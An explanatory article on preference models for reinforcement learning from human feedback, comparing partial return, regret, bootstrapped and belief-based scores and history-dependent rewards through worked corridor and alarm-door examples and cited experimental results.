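# Regret or history-dependent reward: explaining human trajectory comparisons that partial return fails to fit

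## Comparing two segments of behaviour: rewards, values and preference models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training an agent, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a language model, on a task for which nobody has written a good numerical goal. In its most common form, a person, called the labeler, compares two short stretches of the agent's behaviour, called segments, and says which is better. A program fits a reward function to many such answers, then trains the agent to maximise that reward.

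An answer such as "the left one is better" is evidence about the reward only if we assume a rule for how people's answers depend on the reward. This rule is called the preference model. The usual model assumes that labelers add up the rewards in each segment and tend to choose the segment with the larger total, called its partial return. People's answers do not always fit this model, and researchers disagree about how to interpret the mismatch.

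### States, rewards and values

The formal setting is the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of step-by-step decision-making. At each step the agent is in a state $s$ and takes an action $a$, and the environment moves it to a next state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s,a)$. The triple $(s,a,s')$ is called a transition. The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached $s$ (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

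In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five cells, numbered 0 to 4, and its state is the cell it is in. It can step left or right, except in cell 0, where it can only step right. Steps always succeed, so the transitions are deterministic. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, cell 4. Each step gives a reward of −1.

A reward function assigns a number to each transition. A Markov reward, $r(s,a,s')$, depends only on the current transition; in the corridor it is −1 for every step, in either direction. A reward can be history-dependent even when the transitions are Markov. For example, the agent could get a bonus for reaching the goal only if it had visited cell 0 on the way. No function of the current transition could express this bonus, because the cell number doesn't show whether the agent has visited cell 0.

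The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of its rewards over time:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the total penalty for walking from cell 2 to the goal is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. The corridor has no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), so the total penalty is 2.

A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats from any state, and the value of a state is the return to expect from it under such a policy:

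$$V^*(s) = \max_\pi \, \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big]$$

The action value $Q^*$ fixes the first action and lets the agent behave optimally afterwards:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\big]$$

The optimal advantage is the difference between the two, and it measures what the agent gives up by taking $a$ instead of the best action:

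$$A^*(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other. In the corridor the numbers are easy to work out by hand.

| Cell | $V^*$ | $Q^*$ of stepping right | $Q^*$ of stepping left | $A^*$ of stepping left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 | −4 | – | – |
| 1 | −3 | −3 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | −2 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| 3 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| 4 (goal) | 0 | – | – | – |

A step to the left always has an advantage of −2, one unit for the step itself and one for the step needed to undo it. Its reward is −1, the same as for a step to the right. This difference between reward and advantage matters when people compare segments.

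### Fitting a reward to comparisons

A segment $\sigma$ of length $n$ is a sequence of states and actions, $(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,s_n)$. It does not include rewards, so the labeler sees only the behaviour. The two segments in a comparison normally have the same length but can start in different states.

Most preference models have a common shape. They give each segment a score $f(\sigma)$ and pass the difference in scores through the logistic function:

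$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-[f(\sigma_1)-f(\sigma_2)]\big)}$$

Here $\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2$ means that the labeler prefers the first segment. The probability of this is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if the first segment leads by 1 and 88% if it leads by 2. Kaufmann and colleagues review a derivation in which the labeler perceives each score with some random error and picks whichever segment looks better. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the logistic formula follows exactly. This is the Bradley-Terry model, and Elo ratings in chess use the same idea to convert a gap in rating points into a probability of winning. Some versions multiply the score difference by a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which is near zero for a labeler who answers at random and large for one who almost always picks the segment with the higher score.

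All this leaves the score itself open. The standard choice is partial return:

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Fitting starts from a guess $\hat r$, usually a neural network. For every comparison in the dataset the program computes the probability that the preference model, given $\hat r$, assigns to the answer the labeler actually gave. It then adjusts $\hat r$ to make those probabilities as high as possible, which amounts to minimising the cross-entropy loss:

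$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{(\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\mu)} \Big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\Big]$$

The pair $\mu = (\mu_1,\mu_2)$ records the labeler's answer as (1, 0) if they prefer the first segment, (0, 1) if they prefer the second, and (½, ½) for a tie. When the labeler prefers one segment and the model gave that answer probability $p$, the comparison adds $-\log p$ to the loss. A confident correct prediction therefore adds almost nothing, while a prediction of ½ for each segment adds about 0.69 whatever the labeler answers.

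*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled this method up to deep neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They could choose a clip, declare a tie, or say they could not tell, in which case the researchers left the comparison out. With 700 human answers per task, the simulated robots performed nearly as well as agents that had the true reward. The method had less success on Atari, even with 5,500 answers.

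The model in the 2017 paper applies no discounting inside a clip, which could amount to treating the labeler as indifferent to when things happen in it, according to a footnote. It also assumes that labelers answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at some constant rate even when one clip is plainly better. The clips generally began from different states, which the paper acknowledges complicates the interpretation of the answers. The instructions to contractors encouraged judgments based on partial return: "Only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." For the Atari games, contractors were also told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left.

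Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) write in *SP3O*, a paper on learning policies from segment comparisons, that most of the literature still assumes partial return. They add that well-known work on language models uses the total reward of a whole trajectory, while work on robots and games sums reward over a segment.

### Two segments with the same sum

Suppose a labeler compares two segments from the corridor. In segment A the agent walks from cell 1 to cell 2 to cell 3, and in segment B it walks from cell 3 to cell 2 to cell 1. Each segment has two steps with a reward of −1 per step, so each has a partial return of −2. Because the partial returns are equal, the standard model predicts that labelers will split 50:50.

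Most people would surely prefer A, where the agent heads for the goal and finishes one step short of it, to B, where the agent starts one step short and walks away. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) open *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with almost the same case, two segments in a grid where each step has a reward of −1. They say only that they "suspect" readers will favour the segment with the better moves. Assmus and colleagues share the intuition that, in tasks with a goal, an evaluator would rather see the agent approach the goal than retreat from it, even if its average distance from the goal is the same. The average distance is the same here because A and B visit the same three cells.

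These are intuitions, and a poll about the corridor would be better evidence. The closest thing to such a poll is an experiment by Knox and colleagues in which people compared short drives by a delivery van on a grid. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people's choices still varied with how much each drive had improved the van's position, measured as the value of its last state minus the value of its first. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) treats this result as sufficient reason not to use partial return, even for simulating labelers, and adds no new human data on the point.

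Ties of this kind also occurred in the Atari experiments. Many of those games give rewards rarely, so two clips often both had zero reward, and the simulated labeler that Christiano and colleagues used as a benchmark then reported indifference. Human contractors could judge by more than the score. In the racing game Enduro, they tended to reward any progress towards passing another car, and the agent that learned from them did better than one that learned from the game's own score. Knox and colleagues expect the problem wherever the reward stays constant until the end, as in chess or football, and wherever the task is to reach a goal quickly. It should be milder for a simulated robot whose reward depends on its speed, because a second of movement in the right direction raises the sum. This may partly explain why partial return worked so well in the early robot experiments.

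Changing the assumptions about noise leaves the prediction at 50%. The score difference is zero, so it stays zero when multiplied by any rationality coefficient. Mixing in 10% random answers, or replacing the logistic function with any other curve that treats the two segments symmetrically, does not change the prediction either. Discounting within the segment also has no effect, because A and B both give a reward of −1 at the first and second steps.

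Suppose nine in ten labelers choose A. With the true step cost, the two segments have the same partial return, so the standard model predicts 50% for each and has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69 per answer. A model that predicted 90% for A would have an average loss of 0.33, but it would have to score A about 2.2 higher than the other segment.

This calculation fixes the reward at its true value, which a program learning from comparisons does not have. Such a program can still sum rewards over each segment and predict the answers quite well if it fits a higher reward for steps to the right than for steps to the left, but the fitted reward then differs from the true one. A misfit to partial return can therefore appear as bad predictions when the researcher knows the reward, or as a wrong reward when the researcher does not.

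There are two main explanations for why the standard model fails to fit human comparisons. *Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) proposes a replacement for the model and identifies two assumptions in it: that the reward is Markov, and that people judge a segment by the equally weighted sum of its rewards.

The first answer drops the assumption that rewards are Markovian. On this view, the reward for a step depends on what came before it, so a reward function defined on single transitions cannot capture what people want. Christiano and colleagues had suggested in a footnote that the reward could depend on the whole sequence of observations when single observations do not reveal the full state. *PrefMoE* (2026), on learning rewards from inconsistent labelers, describes human preferences as "often non-Markovian".

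The second answer keeps the reward Markov but changes the assumption about how people use it to compare segments. Labelers may judge by regret, meaning how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best available, or by the outcome they expect after the segment ends. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats the regret-based model and partial return as the two mainstream preference models.

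The survey by Kaufmann and colleagues lists these repairs separately, under alternative notions of utility and relaxing the Markov assumption. Either repair would work in the corridor. A history-dependent reward could add a bonus for a second consecutive step towards the goal, while a plain reward of −1 per step is enough if labelers care where the agent is when the segment ends.

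## Scores that count what lies outside the segment

Partial return gives the same score to segment A, the walk from cell 1 to cell 3, and segment B, the walk back. Researchers have proposed several scores that distinguish the two by including something beyond the rewards inside the segment. All of these scores keep the reward Markov and replace partial return in the logistic formula.

Knox and colleagues illustrate the problem with two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car heads for a brick wall and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car nearly hits a wall but escapes with a scrape. Partial return is higher for the first clip because the scrape lowers the reward in the second, while the crash happens after the first clip ends.

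### Regret

The alternative that Knox and colleagues propose is to score the agent's decisions. The regret of a segment is the sum of what the agent gave up with each action:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

Regret is zero when every action in the segment is optimal, and positive otherwise. Less regret is better, so the score $f(\sigma)$ in the logistic formula is negated regret.

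Both steps in segment A are optimal, so its regret is 0. In segment B the agent takes two steps to the left, each with an advantage of −2, so its regret is 4. The probability that a labeler prefers A is therefore $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or about 0.98, compared with 0.5 under partial return. This probability depends on the scale of the reward. If the reward for each step were −0.5 instead of −1, B would have a regret of 2 and the probability would be 0.88.

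### Why the values in between cancel

The definition seems to require a judgment about every action in the segment. When transitions are deterministic, it reduces to something simpler. Write $r_t$ for the reward at step $t$. Each action then leads to exactly one next state, so $Q^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})$ and

$$A^*(s_t,a_t) = r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

For a segment with two steps, the sum of the advantages is

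$$\big[r_0 + V^*(s_1) - V^*(s_0)\big] + \big[r_1 + V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_1)\big] = r_0 + r_1 + V^*(s_2) - V^*(s_0)$$

The value of the middle state, $V^*(s_1)$, appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it drops out. In a longer segment the same happens to every state except the first and the last:

$$-\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$$

This holds in the corridor. Segment A has a partial return of −2, starts in a state worth −3 and ends in a state worth −1, which gives −2 − 1 + 3 = 0. Segment B has the same partial return but starts in a state worth −1 and ends in a state worth −3, which gives −2 − 3 + 1 = −4. The cancellation also works with discounting if the advantage at step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$, and the value of the last state then has weight $\gamma^n$.

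The right-hand side of the equation is the change in expected return. At the start of the segment, the best return the agent can expect is $V^*(s_0)$. By the end, it has collected the partial return and can expect at most another $V^*(s_n)$. In a deterministic world, this total can't exceed $V^*(s_0)$, because $V^*(s_0)$ already assumes the best possible behaviour.

The same formula explains the two cars. If the scrape was the best outcome still available, the escaping car has a regret of zero. The other car starts out safe and ends up about to crash. This loss of value makes its regret large, even though the crash falls outside the clip.

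### A lottery ticket: decisions and outcomes

When transitions involve chance, a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one can turn out well. Negated regret and change in expected return then differ by the amount of luck in the segment:

$$\underbrace{\sum_{t} r_t + V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)}_{\text{change in expected return}} = -\text{regret}(\sigma) + \sum_{t}\underbrace{\big[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1}) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big]}_{\text{luck at step } t}$$

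The luck at a step is the difference between what happened and the expected result of the action. It averages to zero over many repetitions, but a labeler sees only one.

Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100, and nothing happens afterwards. The ticket is worth 0.1 on average, so a buyer loses 0.9 in expectation. The best action is not to buy, so the value of the starting state is 0.

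| Segment | Partial return | Regret | Change in expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not buy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and wins | 99 | 0.9 | 99 |
| Buys and loses | −1 | 0.9 | −1 |

A labeler who judges by change in expected return almost certainly prefers the winning ticket to no ticket. A labeler who judges by regret prefers no ticket with a probability of about 0.71 and is indifferent between a winning and a losing ticket, because the decision was the same for both.

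In the reverse case, a good bet fails. Knox and colleagues describe a choice between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with even odds of winning some amount or losing 10. If the prize is 11, the gamble's average reward is 0.5, so gambling is optimal. A labeler who judges by regret should then tend to prefer a segment in which the agent gambles and loses 10 to one in which it plays safe. Many people would find that hard to do after seeing the loss.

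Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. They add that change in expected return seems the better model for labelers who judge by outcomes, since it includes both the effects of luck and the values of the first and last states. Their human data came from a deterministic task, where the two scores are equal.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat change in expected return and regret as separate preference models. In their example, a delivery van that enters a tunnel comes out of another one chosen at random, and hitting a sheep at one exit gives a reward of −50 and ends the episode. Change in expected return favours the drive with the best outcome, while regret favours the drive with the best decisions. They suggest that answers based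 on partial return and answers based on regret could be useful together, since the former show that winning a lottery is better than losing it and the latter show that buying the ticket was a mistake.

### A grid that may wrap around: true and believed values

Both regret and change in expected return use $V^*$, the true optimal value of a state. A labeler may have a mistaken idea of that value. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore use the bootstrapped return, which adds the labeler's own estimate $V$ of future reward to the partial return:

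$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n)$$

In reinforcement learning, "bootstrapping" means using an estimate of later rewards in place of the rewards themselves. Here $V$ can be any function of the state, and it need not be accurate or based on optimal behaviour.

In one example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly and receives a reward of −1 per step. One path takes a single step to the left edge, and another takes two steps. Their partial returns are −1 and −2, so partial return favours the step to the left. A labeler who thinks the left edge is a dead end may well prefer the longer path. A second labeler has the same goal and differs only in believing that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right, near the treasure. This labeler prefers the step to the left.

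The corridor allows a similar calculation for a retreat from cell 2 to cell 0 and an advance from cell 0 to cell 2. With correct values, the bootstrapped returns are −2 − 4 = −6 for the retreat and −2 − 2 = −4 for the advance, so a labeler prefers the retreat with probability 0.12. If the labeler instead believes that a step left from cell 0 leads straight to the goal, cell 0 seems to be worth −1, while cell 2 is still worth −2. The bootstrapped returns become −3 and −4, and the probability of preferring the retreat rises to 0.73.

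Marklund and Van Roy use the grid to criticise models that sum advantages. Suppose the grid does not wrap around, the labeler thinks it does, and the learning program assumes that the labeler knows the true map. The labeler's answers favour moves to the left, which would make sense on the true map only if there were something valuable there, so the program will fit a large reward at the left edge. If it fits $r$ and $V$ as separate functions, the mistake can go into $V$ and leave $r$ intact. Their Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this works.

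They make the same point with chess, where a labeler who cares only about winning will often prefer segments in which the agent captures the opponent's queen. The capture itself earns no reward, but it should raise the estimated value of the position.

The bootstrapped return has no term for the first state, which matters when segments start in different places. In the corridor, suppose one agent steps from cell 3 to cell 2 and back, and another walks from cell 0 to cell 2. With correct values, the bootstrapped return is −3 for the first agent, which makes no progress, and −4 for the second, which makes steady progress but starts further from the goal. A labeler who judges by bootstrapped return prefers the first agent with probability 0.73. The regrets are 2 and 0, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the second agent with probability 0.88.

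Knox and colleagues also considered a version of this score that uses the true $V^*$, because they thought it plausible that people tend to ignore the value of the first state. In the answers from their delivery task, that value counted for about half as much as regret implies.

### A road along a cliff: optimal and expected behaviour

A labeler can know the environment perfectly and still doubt that the agent will act well in it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The short road is better if the car drives perfectly, both on the stretch shown and afterwards, but the long road is better if the car sometimes swerves. Regret always compares the car's actions with perfect driving, so it favours the cliff road however well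 the car actually drives.

Their belief-based preference model replaces the optimal policy with $\pi_b$, the policy that the labeler believes the agent will follow after training. The advantage $A^{\pi_b}$ is the same difference as $A^*$, with both expected returns taken under this policy instead of the optimal one. The score without discounting is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$$

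Dandekar and colleagues reduce the cliff to a choice between two actions. The safe action gives a reward of 0. The risky action leads to a state where the agent must choose again, between an action that wins and one that loses. Suppose the win is worth 10 and the loss −10. An optimal agent would always pick the winning action, so a labeler who judges by regret prefers the risky action almost every time. If the labeler expects the agent to pick the losing action 60% of the time, the risky action is worth 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. The safe action is then worth 2 more, and the labeler prefers it with probability 0.88.

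The transitions in this example are deterministic. The only uncertainty is about the agent's own later choices, so change in expected return favours the risky action, as regret does.

Optimal advantages are never positive, but advantages under a weaker policy can be. Suppose a labeler thinks the agent in the corridor picks left or right at random whenever it has a choice. Such an agent needs 15 steps on average to reach the goal from cell 1 and 7 from cell 3. The intermediate values cancel as before, so segment A scores −2 − 7 + 15 = 6 and segment B scores −2 − 15 + 7 = −10. Segment A's score is positive because the agent did better than the labeler expected. The gap between the segments is 16, compared with 4 under regret.

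Dandekar and colleagues argue that labelers should assume an optimal agent if they can give unlimited comparisons without errors and the agent can learn and carry out any policy. If the agent has limits, such as noisy actuators, labelers should instead assume the best behaviour it can achieve. In their human study, people's beliefs about a self-driving car affected their answers.

The belief-based score and the bootstrapped return both account for the labeler's beliefs. The belief-based score allows the labeler to be wrong about the agent, but its advantages still come from the real environment. In the bootstrapped return, Marklund and Van Roy's $V$ can reflect mistaken beliefs about the agent or the environment.

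Assmus and colleagues describe the preference model in SP3O as lying between partial return and regret. For a segment of $L$ state-action pairs, numbered from 1, the score is

$$f(\sigma) = \sum_{k=1}^{L-1}\gamma^{k-1} r(s_k,a_k) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(s_L,a_L)$$

Here $\hat{Q}$ is the labeler's estimate of the return from taking the last action and then continuing with the policy that produced the segment. The estimate may be off by a limited amount, and discounting shrinks the effect of this error more in longer segments. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a segment of 50 pairs, the error shrinks to about 61% of its original size.

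This is close to a bootstrapped return, since it counts what could follow the segment but ignores where the segment began. Assmus and colleagues tested their algorithm with simulated labelers, so their experiments are not evidence about how people judge.

### What each score asks of the labeler

The scores differ in how much a labeler has to know. The last column of the table gives the predicted probability that a labeler prefers segment A to segment B in the corridor.

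| Score | What the labeler has to judge | Prefers A |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | The rewards inside the segment | 50% |
| Negated regret | The best action in each state, and the cost of not taking it | 98% |
| Change in expected return | The rewards, and the best achievable return from the first and last states | 98% |
| Bootstrapped return | The rewards, and the return to expect after the last state | 88% with correct values |
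| Belief-based score | The agent's skill, and how each action compares with its usual behaviour | Over 99% if the labeler expects random steps |

One objection to regret is that people can't compute it. Assmus and colleagues point out that a labeler may not know the optimal policy, and in that case can't meaningfully estimate how far an action falls short of it. They think labelers can more easily extrapolate from the behaviour they are watching. Marklund and Van Roy add that one reason to build AI systems is to get help with decisions that people can't make well themselves. Knox and colleagues accept that their model assumes labelers can recognise optimal behaviour, and that this assumption will hold less well where labelers lack expertise. They compare it to a common assumption in imitation learning, that the human demonstrations a program learns from are optimal or nearly so.

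Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran into the difficulty when they taught people to calculate regret and then asked them to apply it in an unfamiliar game. They suspect that the work tired the participants. But they argue that people can follow the regret model without calculating anything, because people who had received no such training already gave answers close to the model's predictions. They suggest that labelers may approximate regret by intuition, citing the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking.

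This reply works well for easy tasks. A preference model only has to predict people's answers, and people can see that the agent in segment B is walking the wrong way without a table of values. The reply is much weaker for a task like expert-level chess, where a novice's intuition about the best move will often be wrong. The novice's answers may still follow a pattern, but it would depend on the novice's beliefs, as in the bootstrapped return.

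### When the scores coincide

These scores make the same predictions for some pairs of segments. With deterministic transitions, negated regret equals change in expected return for every segment. If the two segments also start in the same state, the value of that state cancels when one segment's score is subtracted from the other's, so bootstrapped return with correct optimal values gives the same prediction too.

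If both segments also end in terminal states, no future reward remains to be counted, and Knox and colleagues note that the regret model then reduces to partial return. In the corridor, an agent that walks straight from cell 1 to the goal has a return of −3 and a regret of 0. An agent that first steps back to cell 0 has a return of −5 and a regret of 2. The two segments differ by 2 on both measures, so both models predict that 88% of labelers will prefer the direct route.

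If two segments end in the same state, bootstrapped return agrees with partial return, even when transitions are random. The labeler's estimate $V(s_n)$ is the same for both segments, so it cancels no matter how wrong it is. The belief-based score equals negated regret when the labeler expects the agent to behave optimally.

People who label language model outputs usually compare two complete responses to the same prompt. If each response counts as a single action that ends the episode, the two segments share a start state and both end in a terminal state. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore expect the choice of preference model to matter mainly for tasks with a sequence of decisions, including longer tasks for language models.

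## Rewards that depend on history: the claim and its support

The alternative to the regret explanation is that people compare trajectories by summed reward, but the reward depends on history. In its strongest form, this is a claim about what people want. Some tasks consist of doing things in the right order, and if the state doesn't record that order, no Markov reward can describe the task, however labelers use the reward to compare trajectories.

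### A door and an alarm

Suppose an agent stands in a hallway with an alarm panel and a door, both within reach. It can switch the alarm off, open the door (which swings shut again) or wait. The alarm is on at the start. Opening the door gives a reward of +1 if the alarm is off and −1 if it is on, and the other actions give 0. The state contains only the agent's position, so it is always "hallway".

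In one segment the agent switches the alarm off and then opens the door, and in another it does these in the opposite order. The rewards add up to +1 in the first segment and −1 in the second, so a labeler who sums them prefers the first with probability 0.88.

No Markov reward on this state can reproduce that answer. Both segments contain the same two transitions, so their partial returns are equal whatever numbers we choose for $r(s,a,s')$. Their regrets are equal too, because an action's advantage depends only on the state and the action, and the two segments have the same states and actions in a different order. The values of their first and last states also match, since every state is the same hallway.

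A history-dependent reward takes the whole sequence of states and actions so far as its input. This is the definition that Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, use for tasks with ordered steps. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, summarise the history in a hidden variable $h$, a kind of memory:

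$$f(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t,h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

The function $\delta$ updates the memory after each action. For the door, one bit is enough. It starts at 0, changes to 1 when the agent switches the alarm off, and stays at 1.

### Putting the alarm into the state

The pair $(s,h)$ can now serve as the state. The hallway becomes two states, "alarm on" and "alarm off", and opening the door has a reward of −1 in one and +1 in the other. This reward is Markov, so the usual definitions of value and regret apply again. Alinejad and colleagues do the same with a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of conditions as events occur. Their enlarged process has a copy of the environment for each condition.

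This always works in principle, because the state could contain the entire history. In practice that state would be far too large, since an agent with three actions has about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible sequences of 100 actions. A short summary such as the alarm bit is much better, but Early and colleagues point out that designers typically don't know the right summary in advance.

Whether a reward is history-dependent therefore depends on how the state is described. The same wish about the door is history-dependent if the program records only position, but Markov if it also records the alarm.

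Sometimes the state leaves out something that can't be inferred from the history. If a guard occasionally switches the alarm off from another room, a labeler watching the video might see a red light go out. A program that receives only positions and actions could not tell that the alarm was off, however long its memory, and would need a state that includes the alarm's status.

If the alarm also locked the door, it would affect what happens next as well as the reward, and the environment itself would no longer be Markov in the recorded state. Early and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the hidden variable can respond to events in the environment but can't influence them.

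### Unequal weights

Labelers could also have a Markov reward and give some moments more weight than others:

$$f(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} w_t\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$$

Unequal weights, such as those from discounting within a segment, are easy to confuse with memory because they can also make order matter. Suppose the second step counts double, switching the alarm off is worth 0, and opening the door is worth 1 whether the alarm is on or off. Switching the alarm off and then opening the door scores 2, while the reverse order scores 1. The model gives the correct segment the higher score even though it does not represent the alarm's state.

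Fixed weights and the history-dependent reward score other segments differently. With fixed weights, switching the alarm off at the first step instead of waiting changes the score by the same amount whatever the agent does next. With the history-dependent reward, switching it off first adds 2 if the agent then opens the door and nothing if the agent then waits.

This argument assumes that the weights depend only on a step's position in the segment. If they can also depend on the other steps, a model can give more weight to opening the door when the agent has already dealt with the alarm, so it can capture this effect of history without the memory.

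### A reward model with a memory

Early and colleagues built a model that learns the memory and the reward together. It uses an LSTM, a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries some numbers forward. In their main experiments it carries two. The version that did best on average works as follows:

1. One network turns the current state and action into a set of features.
2. The LSTM uses these features to update its two numbers.
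3. Another network reads the updated numbers and the features, and predicts the reward for this step.
4. The program adds up the predicted rewards, compares the total with a label for the whole trajectory, and adjusts all the networks to reduce the squared error.

The agent later trains on these predicted rewards, with the two numbers added to its state.

The researchers tested this on five simulated tasks. One, called Key, closely resembles the example of the door and the alarm. An agent moves around a square and earns a reward of 1 for each step in a treasure zone, but only if it has already collected a key from another zone. The state contains the agent's coordinates but doesn't record whether it has the key. The researchers generated 5,000 trajectories of 100 random moves, selected so that half reached the treasure with the key, and labeled each with its true return.

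A baseline model without memory had a mean squared error of 7.76 when predicting returns on this task, compared with 0.39 for the version described above. The typical error fell from about 2.8 points of return to 0.6. The two learned numbers also separated moments before the agent had the key from moments after. Agents given the true reward but not the hidden variable did poorly, while agents with the learned memory did nearly as well as those given both.

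These results show that a model can recover a history-dependent reward from labels on whole trajectories, but they are not evidence that people have such rewards. The researchers designed every task so that the reward depended on history, and a program labelled each trajectory with its exact return, which carries much more information than a choice between two clips. When Early and colleagues tested noisy labels, they generally had to swap at least 30% of them before their model did as badly as the memoryless model did with clean labels. They left comparisons and human labels to future work, and had no regret model among their baselines.

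### Preference Transformer

Kim and colleagues used human comparisons. Their model, Preference Transformer, allows both a history-dependent reward and unequal weights:

$$f(\sigma)=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} w_t(\sigma)\;\hat r(s_0,a_0,\dots,s_t,a_t)$$

The model is built from transformer layers, the kind of network behind most language models. The first part processes the segment in order, so its output at each step depends only on that step and earlier ones. The second part converts each output into a reward $\hat r$ and compares all the steps with each other, including later ones, to set the weights $w_t$, which add up to 1. Fitting then works as it does with partial return.

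The model's memory starts at the beginning of the segment, so it would have no record of an alarm that the agent switched off before then. When an agent trains on the learned reward, the model takes a window of recent steps and supplies only $\hat r$, without the weights. The agent therefore maximises an unweighted sum of rewards, although the rewards were fitted as part of a weighted sum.

Kim and colleagues labeled the data themselves, watching pairs of three-second clips and making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons for each dataset. The tasks involved a four-legged "ant" robot in a maze, two simulated robots that hop or walk, and a robot arm that lifts a cube or moves a can. The two baselines weighted all timesteps equally. One used a Markov reward, and the other used a history-dependent reward with the LSTM design of Early and colleagues. Kim and colleagues also repeated the experiments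 with synthetic labels from a program that always chose the segment with the larger sum of task rewards.

| Task | Labels | Markov reward | LSTM reward | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Ant in a maze | Synthetic | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| Hopping and walking | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Hopping and walking | Synthetic | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
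| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |
| Robot arm | Synthetic | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |

The numbers are averages over four datasets per task, with eight training runs per dataset. The arm scores are success rates in percent. On the other tasks, a random agent scores 0 and an expert scores 100. Agents trained on the true task reward scored 58.8 in the maze, 84.4 at hopping and walking, and 78.6 with the arm.

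With human labels, Preference Transformer had the best average on all three tasks, with a large lead in the maze. There, it beat the Markov model by 29 points with human labels and by 24 with synthetic labels, which follow partial return exactly. Most of that advantage therefore can't be due to history-dependence in people's preferences. It beat the LSTM model by 25 points with human labels and by 11 with synthetic ones, but the LSTM model also has access to history. Kim and colleagues suspect that access to history helps the model produce a reward that agents can learn from more easily.

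The results for hopping and walking are more favourable to the claim. Preference Transformer and the Markov model almost tied with synthetic labels, but were 21 points apart with human labels. But most of this gap comes from one hopping dataset, on which the Markov model averaged 12 with a standard deviation of 30 across runs.

Adding memory alone helped less. With human labels, the LSTM model beat the Markov model by only 4 points in the maze and did worse with the arm. No baseline combined a Markov reward with learned weights, so we can't tell from this experiment whether Preference Transformer's gains came from the memory, the weights or the transformer itself.

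The agents also did well without a memory of their own, which is odd if the reward really depended on history. In the main experiments they saw only the current state, a limitation that seriously hurt agents in the tasks of Early and colleagues. When Kim and colleagues gave their agents a little history, the previous predicted reward, Preference Transformer's average in the maze fell from 49 to 38. They attributed the drop to the training algorithm, which other researchers had designed and tuned for Markov problems.

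The labeling instructions for the maze are a further complication. Their first priority was reaching the goal quickly without wandering or falling. Labelers were to mark down an ant moving away from the goal, even if it was closer to the goal than the other ant. This resembles preferring the agent that walks towards the goal in the corridor, and regret predicts the same preference. Kim and colleagues didn't compare their model with a regret model, and they mention combining the two only as future work.

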